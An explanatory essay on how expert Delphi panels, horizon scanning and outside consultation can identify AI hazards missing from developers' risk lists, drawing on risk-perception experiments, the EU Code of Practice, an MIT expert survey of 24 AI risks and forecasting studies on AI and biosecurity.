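# Expert panels, horizon scanning and outside consultation as ways to find new AI hazards

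## What are these methods, and why look outside the developer's own team?

Hazard identification is the first step in managing a technology's risks, because no one can test for a danger or guard against it until someone has named it. Companies that build the most advanced AI models do this in safety frameworks, published documents that set out the severe risks a developer tracks and what it does about them. The lists of risks are short, and developers base their tests on them. For example, a team that tracks help with biological weapons writes questions about pathogens, picks a score that would worry it and decides what to do if a model reaches that score. Because no one writes questions about an unnamed danger, a model can pass all of its developer's tests and still pose that danger. Expert panels, horizon scans, scenario workshops and outside consultation are ways of searching for hazards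 the list leaves out.

A hazard here means something that could cause harm, and a risk is a hazard together with its likelihood and severity. An unlisted hazard is one missing from the list a developer or regulator is working from, even if academics may have written about it for years. Usage varies. Fischhoff, in *Risk*, a guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, applies "hazard" to any activity or technology that produces a risk. By that definition, the AI model itself would be the hazard.

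Whether a hazard counts as unlisted also depends on how broadly the developer defines the entries on its list. Fischhoff asks whether the collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife was a unique miscommunication or one case of a large class of problems between pilots and controllers. Similarly, an entry for "manipulation" on an AI hazard list might or might not include a user growing emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Because a developer could say afterwards that the entry had covered the case all along, a fairer test is whether anyone on the team had looked for it.

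Four families of methods are meant to extend such lists. In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously in several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. This is a form of structured expert elicitation, which collects experts' judgements through a fixed procedure meant to limit group pressure and bias. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs of emerging issues that few people have noticed yet.

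In a scenario workshop, participants work through possible courses of events to see what could go wrong. The last family of methods is direct consultation with people outside the team. A developer may invite specialists to do red teaming, which means deliberately probing a model for harmful or unexpected behaviour. It may also consult users, affected groups or members of the public through interviews, surveys, workshops and tests, which are called participatory methods.

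Any of the four methods can use an open round, in which participants propose their own items before they see any list, or a closed list, which they can rate but not extend. Experts who only score a closed list will never produce an unlisted hazard, however many rounds they complete. The first thing to check in any Delphi study of AI risks, including the one from MIT, is therefore whether participants could propose their own items.

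### Why people miss what a list leaves out

These methods are worth the effort because even a careful team may not see the gaps in its own list. Experiments on other subjects suggest that people are bad at spotting such gaps. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, described a study they had published two years earlier that used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Designers of nuclear and chemical plants use fault trees to organise their thinking, but the one in the study was for a car that will not start.

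One of three groups of college students saw the full tree, which had six named branches (such as the battery, the ignition and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The other two groups each saw a pruned tree with three of the six named branches missing. The students then estimated how many of every 100 trip delays from starting failures were caused by each branch on their diagram. All of them were told in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

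If people noticed what was missing, those with a pruned tree should have moved the share of the absent causes into "other". The group that saw the full tree assigned .078 of the failures to "other" and .390 to the starting system, ignition and mischief branches combined. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have assigned .468 to "other", six times as much, but they only roughly doubled it. They moved only about a fifth of the missing share to "other" and spread the rest over the causes still listed. A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a starting failure, from any cause, was less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

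That last finding may be the more worrying one for anyone who works from a list of dangers. A short list can draw too much attention to its own entries and also make the whole technology look safer. The experiment used the estimates of the group with the full tree as its benchmark, not repair records, so we can't tell from it which group was closer to the truth about cars. It does show that people's estimates hardly changed when a large part of the tree was left out.

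Expertise helps, though accounts differ on how much. Slovic and colleagues gave the task to professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience and found them "almost as insensitive" to the deletions as the students. Heuer (1999) describes the mechanics' result more favourably in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that grew out of articles for the CIA. He notes that they raised "other" by half as much as they should have, and that people who were not mechanics did much worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later supported Heuer on the value of knowledge, finding that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they too failed to adjust completely. An AI developer's safety staff are at best in the same position as the mechanics, because a mechanic with 15 years' experience has seen most of the ways a car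 can fail.

The reason this happens is less settled. Russo and Kolzow (1994) compare three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The first is availability, meaning that people don't think of causes that are out of sight. The second is ambiguity about which causes belong under which heading. The third is credibility, roughly the trust people place in a diagram they are given. If misplaced trust were the only cause, telling a team that its list is incomplete should fix the problem, but the students in the original study had read such a warning.

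Evidence for the availability heuristic also comes from outside the laboratory. Slovic and colleagues cite Kates (1962), who found that people living and working on flood plains seemed unable to picture floods that had never occurred. Recent floods appeared to set an upper limit on the losses that concerned managers. A new kind of AI system has a short record of accidents, so a team that relies on memory has little to draw on.

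### How much people forget to list

The fault-tree task measured how people divide up percentages and did not ask them to write a list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, came closer to a safety team's situation by asking business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important decision of their own. The students then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about 30 and matched these to what they had already written. Any ticked item without a match was something the student cared about but had failed to list.

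| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives (average) | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choice of MBA programme, with importance ranked about a week later | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choice of summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, the students missed slightly more than half of their objectives, including important ones. In the second study, 35% failed to list the objective they later ranked first. In the third, students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed. The students in the third study were choosing an internship at the time, had a week to think, received a reminder halfway through and were encouraged to consult other people.

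Some of the gap may come from the method, since ticking a plausible item is easier than thinking of it. As a partial check, Bond and colleagues added an invented objective to the final rating task of the third study. Students gave it only 2.9, so they were not approving whatever they saw. Students were also generous in matching their own items to those on the master list, which made their lists look more complete than they were and the gap look smaller.

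These experiments may apply only partly to AI hazards, because they concern things that people already knew and valued, and participants had a master list to jog their memory. No such list exists for the hazards of a new model. In the internship study, however, the researchers built the master list partly from the students' own answers, so some of what one student overlooked appeared in another's answers. An open round pools independent lists in the same way, so it can recover a good deal before anyone discovers anything new.

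A team can also do better without outside help. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, gave two reasons why people produce short lists of objectives. People do not think broadly enough about the range of objectives, and they do not think deeply enough within the range they have considered. They produced longer lists, with no loss of quality, when they were given the names of categories, or when they were challenged to do better and warned that important items were missing. Sample objectives, or a challenge without the warning, helped less. A developer that has not tried these simple steps in-house has a weak case for saying that it has searched thoroughly. However, the steps work on what the team already knows, and outsiders are worth consulting mainly for knowledge the team lacks.

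### What outsiders might know

Fischhoff illustrates this problem with a journalist covering an environmental story, who has to find out what the experts do not know they do not know. Fischhoff first suggests consulting several experts with backgrounds as different as possible, but cautions that the available experts may all share the same limits of perspective. Ten machine-learning researchers from ten universities could be such a group. The second suggestion is a checklist, which helps people use everything they know and admit what they have left out, but does not give them new knowledge.

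Employment can also narrow experts' view of hazards. Fischhoff notes that in some fields, knowledge is so specialised that every relevant expert may work for the technology's promoters, "leaving no one competent to discover troublesome facts". People outside science hold some of the needed knowledge. Workers know how people really use respirators on the job, and civil defence officials know how an evacuation plan is likely to go. The equivalent for AI would be a teacher or nurse who sees how people use a chatbot when no researcher is present.

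Searching widely has drawbacks. Slovic and colleagues point out that merely discussing an improbable hazard makes it easier to imagine, and so makes it seem riskier regardless of the evidence. Leading recombinant DNA researchers soon regretted publicly raising the remote possibility of contamination by newly created organisms. Fischhoff adds that putting one hazard on the agenda encourages neglect of others. A method that lists a hundred new hazards for a team with time to study five has not obviously made anyone safer, so the false alarms of these methods matter as well as their discoveries.

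### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules now partly cover the search for new AI hazards. The EU Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in 2025, is a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter deals with the most capable models and their systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms that such models could cause.

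Measure 2.1 of that chapter requires providers to always consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also run a structured process to identify risks beyond those four, in which they list risks that could stem from the model, analyse their characteristics and decide which are systemic. The Code supplies broad types of risk to start from, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights. These types work much like the category names that lengthened people's lists in the 2010 experiments.

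A signatory therefore has to look for risks beyond the four specified ones, but it can largely choose how. Measure 3.1, on gathering model-independent information, gives expert interviews or panels, lay interviews, surveys and community consultations as examples of suitable methods, along with desk methods such as web searches and literature reviews. The outside methods are optional, so a provider can follow the measure with a structured process carried out entirely in-house.

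### Naming, rating and measuring

Much of the work outside experts do for AI developers is rating or measuring known hazards, so it would not identify new ones even if every provider consulted them. Naming new hazards is a different task, as Fischhoff illustrates with operators in an industrial plant. An expert listing the mistakes operators might make searches memory for past errors, but estimating how often each mistake will happen requires combining many experiences and projecting them forward. Different people may be good at the two tasks, and experts have to be asked about them in different ways.

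People who succeed at one of these tasks may still fail at the others. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of a civic group, the League of Women Voters, estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes, or judged which of two causes kills more. The researchers supplied the causes, so nobody had to think of any. Participants still rated homicide about as frequent as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Measurement can also fail when experts already know the hazard. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven internationally known engineers to estimate how high an embankment would have to be before its clay foundation gave way, giving a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it.

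Rating or measuring a known risk is different from finding a hazard that the developer's team had missed. A survey that ranks 20 listed AI risks is a rating exercise, while specialists who test whether an AI model gives useful help with a known pathogen are measuring. Both can change what a developer does, and a measurement may well show that a listed danger is far worse than the team had believed.

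Crediting a method with naming a hazard requires the list of hazards from before the method was used and a dated record of the new entry. Memory is a poor substitute for these records. Fischhoff reports experiments in which people who knew how events had turned out exaggerated what anyone could have foreseen and misremembered their own predictions to match. Developers who say they always had a hazard in mind could be making the same error, and so could outsiders who say they warned of it.

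## How does a Delphi panel work, and can it add a risk that was not on the list?

A Delphi panel can add hazards to a list if it starts with an open round and the unusual proposals survive the later rounds, in which the whole panel scores them. The method began as a way of answering set questions. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher developed it early in the Cold War at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In an experiment that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount, so they did not have to identify the danger themselves. Soon afterwards, Theodore Gordon and Helmer began a RAND study of long-range trends with an open round, asking panellists to list future breakthroughs themselves.

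### The procedure, step by step

Organisers first recruit experts, preferably from several disciplines and employers, because the later rounds can only spread knowledge that someone on the panel already has.

In an open first round, each expert works alone to answer a broad question, such as what could go wrong with a system. The organisers then combine the answers into a list, merging duplicates. This helps catch risks the organisers missed. A closed first round, which starts from a list the organisers wrote or borrowed, takes less time and makes the results easier to compare.

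The experts then rate each item anonymously and give their reasons in writing. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the others, and lets people change their minds without losing face. Panellists can weigh each other's arguments as well as their ratings.

Next, the organisers send everyone the spread of scores and the reasons, without names, and the experts may revise their answers. This feedback shares facts that only some panellists knew and exposes disagreements that arose because people read the question differently. But people may also drift towards the majority or towards authority. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes Delphi panels as one way to grade developers' safety frameworks, warns that participants may move towards "leading" experts instead of the strongest arguments. In its version, participants also discuss the answers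 in a workshop between rounds, where they may well learn who holds which view.

Organisers may end a Delphi panel after a number of rounds fixed in advance, or continue until the panel agrees or the answers stop changing. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, a study of Delphi panels in medicine, points out that researchers have no agreed definition of "consensus" and should therefore set the required level of agreement before they begin. Otherwise they could pick a threshold that suits them after seeing the answers. Even when a panel meets a strict threshold, the answer it agrees on can be false.

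### Does it work better than a meeting?

Most of the research on this question concerns accuracy. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of combining opinions. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Delphi was also more accurate than a simple average of people's first, independent answers in twelve comparisons, less accurate in two and tied in two. These experiments show that feedback and revision can improve an estimate, but many of them used students, simplified versions of the method and questions with known answers. They do not show whether a panel of professionals would think of a hazard that a developer had missed.

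Harold Sackman, who also worked at RAND, attacked the method in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). He argued that Delphi studies ignored accepted standards for questionnaires and sampling, that repeated feedback pressed experts to agree with views they did not really hold, and that anonymity freed them from answering for what they said. He concluded that people should stop using Delphi until someone had shown that it was scientifically sound.

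Goldschmidt (1975) replied that many Delphi studies were indeed poor, but that this did not discredit the method. Coates (1975), in *In Defense of Delphi*, thought Sackman was wrong to judge Delphi as scientific measurement, because people use it for complex problems that no adequate model covers. Which side is right depends on what the panel produces. Sackman's complaint is serious when a panel publishes a probability, because readers may take it for a measurement. It matters much less for an open round, which produces ideas to investigate and does not require panelists to agree.

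The best experimental support for open rounds comes from research on brainstorming. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) compared groups who talked together with equal numbers of people who worked alone and whose ideas the researchers pooled, counting duplicates once. The people working alone produced more ideas, as in most earlier experiments. To find out why, Diehl and Stroebe put participants in separate rooms and let some of them speak only when a light showed that nobody else was talking. These restricted participants produced roughly half as many ideas as those who could speak freely, and did about as badly as real groups. Waiting for a turn therefore seemed to explain most of the loss.

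In an open Delphi round, everyone writes at the same time, so nobody has to wait for a turn. This is a good reason to collect hazards in writing before any meeting. However, the participants were suggesting ideas about general social questions, and a longer list of ideas may still lack the one that specialists had overlooked.

### What 272 experts said about 24 AI risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. The core team came from MIT and the University of Queensland, and an Australian bank paid for the work. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through direct invitations, referrals, a public sign-up form and professional networks. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance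 and risk. Most were from universities or other research organisations, and only nine reported working for a frontier AI company.

Each expert chose the subjects they knew about and rated only those, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as they were ("business as usual") and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to address AI risks. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industry sectors were to each risk, and how much responsibility each kind of actor had for dealing with it.

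In the October and November rounds, panellists saw histograms of the group's answers, one another's comments without names, and summaries of those comments, and could revise their own responses. Of the panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues declared consensus if at least 90% of the ratings lay within one point of the median and more than a set share fell exactly on it. That share is 60% in the paper's methods section but 50% in its supplement. They did not apply a consensus rule to severity, because a threshold would have hidden how unsure the experts were. The probabilities of catastrophe are therefore averages, and the experts disagreed sharply about them. The five risks with the highest average severity were as follows.

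| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge of it | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | above 5% |

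"Dangerous capabilities" here means abilities of the AI system itself, such as deception or weapons design, whether or not anyone means to misuse them. "Competitive dynamics" means the pressure on developers and states to race. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

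These numbers are high partly because of how catastrophe was defined. The harm scale had ten columns, and its top level included more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or more, or the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group involved, told experts to use the highest level if several types of harm were possible. An expert who expected AI-assisted fraud to cost $100 billion and kill nobody would therefore have counted it as catastrophic. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do.

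The panel agreed more on who is exposed and who should act. It rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. It assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Agreement was concentrated at the top of the scale, with experts reaching consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

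### Why the panel could not add a twenty-fifth risk

All 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database whose authors collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories. Saeri and colleagues chose this taxonomy because they wanted categories that did not overlap and together covered the whole field. They describe no step at which a panellist could propose another risk, so the study could only produce scores for the 24 already on the list.

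That was reasonable for a study meant to set priorities, and its results can be useful to a developer with a shorter list. For example, power centralisation is not among the four risks that providers are always to consider under the EU Code of Practice. A developer who had left it out might reconsider after seeing the panel's rating. But the risk was already in earlier frameworks, which the developer could have read without a panel.

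Broad categories also make new risks hard to see. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone person misusing an off-the-shelf tool. An expert who had thought of a new kind of attack would have had to score it together with everything else in that category, and the score would not have shown that anything was new.

The experts could also write comments, and some used them to object to the form. One asked for another kind of actor to be added, a person refused a loan or a job because of a biased AI system. The study's "affected stakeholder" category probably covered this person already, but the request shows that panellists will try to extend a list when they think something is missing, even without being asked.

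### How the form shapes the answer

The clearest case of a poor fit was AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems become sentient and people mistreat them. None of the ten columns in the harm scale allowed for an AI system as the victim. Experts were instructed to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". They found this difficult, and several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question's framing. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main charts and cautioned readers not to take its low ratings to mean the risk is unimportant.

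The comments contain much that the scores left out. One expert thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk was nothing, but added that if AI systems could suffer, people might suddenly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. Experts cannot express this combination of a tiny probability and an enormous harm on a scale whose top level starts at a million deaths or a $100 billion loss.

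Two other experts were more concerned about the opposite mistake, in which people believe an AI system is conscious when it is not and make harmful decisions as a result. This hazard differs from mistreating a sentient machine and would call for different precautions. The study's entry on overreliance, which mentions people treating AI systems as human, covers part of it. Under AI welfare, however, experts gave a single score for both concerns, so nobody could tell from the score which one an expert had in mind.

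Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on AI, ranked 20th of the 24 risks on severity. It ranked eighth when all the experts could pick up to three risks that concerned them most, without using the harm scale. Saeri and colleagues offer as possible explanations that the experts were weighing concerns the scale did not fully capture, and that they were now also choosing risks outside their own expertise. A developer who saw only the severity ranking would have little reason to study emotional dependence.

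A team that wants to find unlisted hazards in a closed study should therefore read all the written comments for anything that has no row in the questionnaire, rather than rely on published extracts. Saeri and colleagues printed three to five comments on each risk, and one of their criteria was that a comment should reflect a pattern across several experts. That criterion makes sense for showing what the panel thought, but it makes a warning from only one person less likely to appear.

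### Panels that wrote their own lists

Mahl, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health*, began with open questions about how health authorities could use AI to communicate during emergencies, work with communities and counter false information. Of the 171 people they invited, 54 experts from 27 countries completed the first survey in 2024. The researchers merged similar answers into a list of 20 challenges and risks and a list of 21 opportunities. In the second round, 34 of the experts chose the three items from each list that they thought most important.

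The panel's members produced all 20 entries. It is unclear how many were new, because Mahl and colleagues did not compare the result with an earlier list. The top entries were familiar: algorithmic bias, data privacy, malicious use and the problem of verifying content. Bias was already among the drawbacks that the paper's introduction cited from previous research. Some others, such as a health authority's dependence on its AI provider, are more specific to the setting and might well be missing from a general list of AI risks. The panelists were specialists in public health and communication, and nearly half rated their knowledge of AI as basic, so their best contribution was probably to explain how a known weakness in AI would cause trouble in their own work.

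The second round also shows that an unusual item can rank low after an open first round. Provider dependency and oversimplified communication each had the support of one expert in 34, and both finished in the bottom quarter. The researchers reported the complete list, but a developer who asked only for the top five would have missed both items.

Organisers can also start with a list and let the panel add to it. *Identification of joint-specific risk factors for risk adjustment in total knee arthroplasty*, a German study of knee replacements, started with risk factors from the medical literature. Panellists scored each one from −2 to +2, and those with an average of at least +1 went through to the second round. Factors that the panellists suggested themselves went through without a first-round vote. An AI study could do the same with very little extra effort. It may produce fewer ideas than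 starting without a list, since the fault-tree experiments suggest that people who have seen a list find it hard to notice what is missing. It is safer to ask the experts for their own items first and show them the list afterwards, much as Bond and colleagues did with the students' objectives.

Another option is to identify risks by other means and use Delphi only to rate them. *Risks on the Horizon* (2024), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, did this. The team first collected weak signals and used them to write ten short stories about possible futures. In a series of workshops, more than 60 people then traced the knock-on effects, good and bad, that the events in these stories might have. They described 44 possible developments and 40 risks that mattered for the future of the European Union, and the team sorted the risks into ten clusters. After that, 92 participants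 in a Delphi survey rated how serious each risk was. They considered three risks potentially existential for humanity: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and loss of power by humans. AI appears in the same cluster as this last risk.

In this study, stories and workshops produced the list, and the Delphi survey ranked it. The Joint Research Centre team says that many of the ten clusters were already known and that its contribution was to connect them with the developments that might lead to them. An annual scan in conservation science combines the two tasks by having participants submit issues and then score them in Delphi-style rounds.

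### How averaging loses a warning

Even after a panellist proposes an unlisted hazard, the rule for choosing which items to keep can remove it. Suppose 20 panellists score the hazard from 0 to 10. Four know of evidence for it and give it 10, while the other 16 have never seen any and give it 3. The mean is (4 × 10 + 16 × 3) ÷ 20 = 4.4. If the organisers keep only items with a mean of 5 or more, they drop this one. If they also keep any item that at least a fifth of the panel scores 9 or higher, it stays.

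Both rules are illustrative and don't come from a particular study. The table applies them to the same hazard with different numbers of panellists who know about it. Everyone else still gives it a 3.

| Panellists scoring it 10 | Mean score | Kept by a mean of 5 or more? | Kept if a fifth score it 9 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 3.35 | No | No |
| 4 of 20 | 4.4 | No | Yes |
| 6 of 20 | 5.1 | Yes | Yes |

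With the mean alone, a hazard needs six informed supporters out of 20, and a hazard that six members of a mixed panel already know about is unlikely to be much of a discovery. The second rule reduces the requirement to four, but a warning from a single expert still fails. That warning needs someone who reads the reasons behind every very high score and can put the item forward by hand. Feedback between rounds should also help if the expert's reasons persuade some of the 16, but it may also pull the expert's own score down towards 3.

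Some panels have used a combined rule. *The doMESTIC RISK Tool*, a Delphi study on which home-care patients most need a pharmacist's help, included a risk factor if its mean rating was at least 5.0 on a scale from 0 to 6, or if at least four panellists named it as a favourite. The MIT study reduced the problem instead by having experts rate only the subjects they said they knew, so that people with no knowledge of a risk did not distort its score.

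Rules that protect minority views let in more false alarms, because four panellists can share a mistaken enthusiasm as easily as real knowledge. One way to limit this problem is to investigate each minority item briefly before deciding whether to keep it on the list permanently.

### Better estimates, and wrong dates

Like Delphi, several other protocols for consulting experts are designed to reduce bias. In Cooke's method, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, and those who do well get more weight in the final result. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first make private judgements, then a facilitator guides them through discussion to a single probability distribution that they can all accept as reasonable. In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss the differences and estimate again, and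 the organisers average the second set. All three mainly improve the answer to a question that someone has already asked, such as how likely a known hazard is.

Even for known hazards, experts can be badly wrong about when an AI system will gain a particular ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test about solving problems in virology experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, and later models score well above the virologists.

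The error mattered because the experts' risk estimate depended on this event. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. AI met that condition about five years earlier than they had predicted. A developer who relied on the panel's dates to decide when to start testing would have started too late.

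A later study from the institute found an error in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had AI models from the summer of 2025. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The group without AI did about as well, at 6.6%, against a forecast of 12%.

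The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with AI, while the superforecasters predicted 16%. The panels were small, and the difference between the virologists and everyone else could be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the people who know the laboratory best also know how much an AI model helps a beginner. They may have forgotten how hard the tasks are for someone who has never done them.

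After Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the results and one another's predictions, their estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together, as estimates often do in a Delphi study, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also expected slow progress in the laboratory, predicting that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Similar panels have been far off in both directions, so a developer would be unwise to remove a hazard from its list because experts think it is several years away.

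## How does horizon scanning turn early signs into named hazards?

Horizon scanners collect scattered signs of change, group those that seem related and describe what they might lead to. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, gives an example from the war in Ukraine. Both armies fly drones that trail fibre-optic cables, because the enemy cannot jam a cable. Each drone typically leaves behind 5 to 20 km of plastic. This litter may amount to 2,900 km for every kilometre of the Ukrainian front line, enough to kill birds, wild mammals and livestock. Similar drones have appeared in Mali and Myanmar. Connecting these reports, which a conservationist could have read separately as military news and a local nuisance, gives the hazard a name and a cause, and points to possible remedies such as biodegradable cable.

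A single early sign is usually hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) points out that nobody can be sure a weak signal was an early indicator until the trend has appeared or failed to appear. One of its examples is a rise in internet searches about conjunctivitis, which might be the first trace of a new infection or only reflect a high pollen count. *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning* (Amanatidou, Butter and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes weak signals from emerging issues, which take shape when several signals combine.

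### Looking for new issues and following known ones

Amanatidou and colleagues describe two approaches they tried in a European project on emerging science and technology. In exploratory scanning, the scanners start with no particular issue in mind. They combine a field, such as healthcare, with general search words like "breakthroughs", "tensions" or "crisis", and search research papers, blogs and conference proceedings. Experts pick the most promising signals, judging how plausible, new and potentially important the underlying issue is. The scanners then group these signals into possible issues.

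Issue-centred scanning begins with an issue that someone has already described. The scanners choose a document that traces the issue from present facts to a large future impact, then look for further signals that support or contradict that account. Amanatidou and colleagues compare exploratory scanning to generating a hypothesis and issue-centred scanning to evaluating one. An AI developer needs exploratory scanning to discover unlisted hazards, while issue-centred scanning is more useful for checking whether a listed hazard is growing or changing.

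The project also showed how easily the organizers of a scan can expect too much of volunteers. The team set up a wiki where anyone could describe an emerging issue, but most contributors did not want to write full articles about things others had already covered and tended to send links instead.

### How the conservation scan works

Conservation scientists have run an exploratory scan every year since 2009. They started partly because biofuel policies had taken them by surprise. President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in 2006, and the European Union followed with similar policies, before conservationists had discussed how these might harm the environment. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that it seemed people could have foreseen the problem if they had been looking for it. Most of the issues in the first scan, including microplastics,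 have since grown in importance.

About 25 people usually take part. For the 2026 edition, 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers reduced 96 issues to 15.

| Step | What happened in the 2026 scan | Issues left |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Each participant proposed two to five issues | 96 |
| Screening | Organisers removed six issues about current funding politics and merged two pairs of duplicates | 88 |
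| First scoring | Participants privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact | 35 |
| Investigation | Each participant examined four or five issues that other people had proposed | 35 |
| Workshop | The group discussed each issue, and participants scored it again | 15 |

In the submission step, participants send short summaries by email, and the organisers circulate them without names. Participants also consult other people before they submit, an estimated 700 for the 2026 scan. Five of that scan's final 15 issues, including the drone cables, came from people who did not co-author the paper. A developer who asks panel members only for their own ideas would miss contributions like these.

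Participants look for issues that are new, plausible and potentially important. Because some people give higher scores than others, the organisers convert each person's scores into ranks. They also send out the list in three different orders so that people don't all score the same issues last, when they are tired of scoring.

Two or three people investigate each issue, looking for evidence on both sides. Organisers usually choose people who are not experts in the issue, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions, and expect the experts to contribute in the workshop anyway. In the workshop, the group also asks whether an issue is new or an old one under another name. CSER, a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risks, has taken part in several such scans and recommends secretly asking some participants to argue against any emerging consensus.

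The final list contains the 15 issues with the best median ranks. According to Sutherland and Ockendon, the organisers use medians instead of means to reduce bias, so that a few enthusiasts cannot push an issue up the list. Using medians also makes it easier to lose a warning that only a few people understand. If six of 26 participants rank an issue first out of 35 and the other 20 rank it 30th, its mean rank is about 23, but its median is 30, the same as if all 26 had ranked it 30th.

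### Why participants drift towards familiar issues

Even when organisers ask for new issues, participants tend to favour important ones they already know. One likely reason is that familiar issues have more evidence behind them, which makes obscure ones look speculative. Firm chairing helps, and so does asking every participant whether they have heard of each issue. The organisers can then drop issues that too many people know, without a long argument about what counts as new.

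In the 2026 scan, three shortlisted issues failed this test because more than 55% of participants had heard of them. Participants could ask to keep a well-known or low-ranked issue if they thought it was significant enough, and the group kept one issue this way. In a scan of AI hazards, a similar rule could keep a warning that only a few participants support.

Because of this filter, the published list does not rank the greatest dangers to wildlife. Sutherland and colleagues left out recent cuts to conservation funding because these were already happening and widely discussed. "New" means new to conservationists, so the list includes the risks of mirror life (cells built from mirror images of natural molecules), even though other scientists had already made urgent calls to prevent them.

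An AI panel could make the opposite mistake and reject a hazard as too familiar even though the developer has never tested for it. Organisers who work for a developer should therefore check every proposal against the developer's written list before dropping it.

In Sutherland and Ockendon's experience, specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, work better than vague questions that many people have heard of and that are hard to respond to. Specific issues probably work better for AI too, since a team can design a test for a particular failure more easily than for "harm to society".

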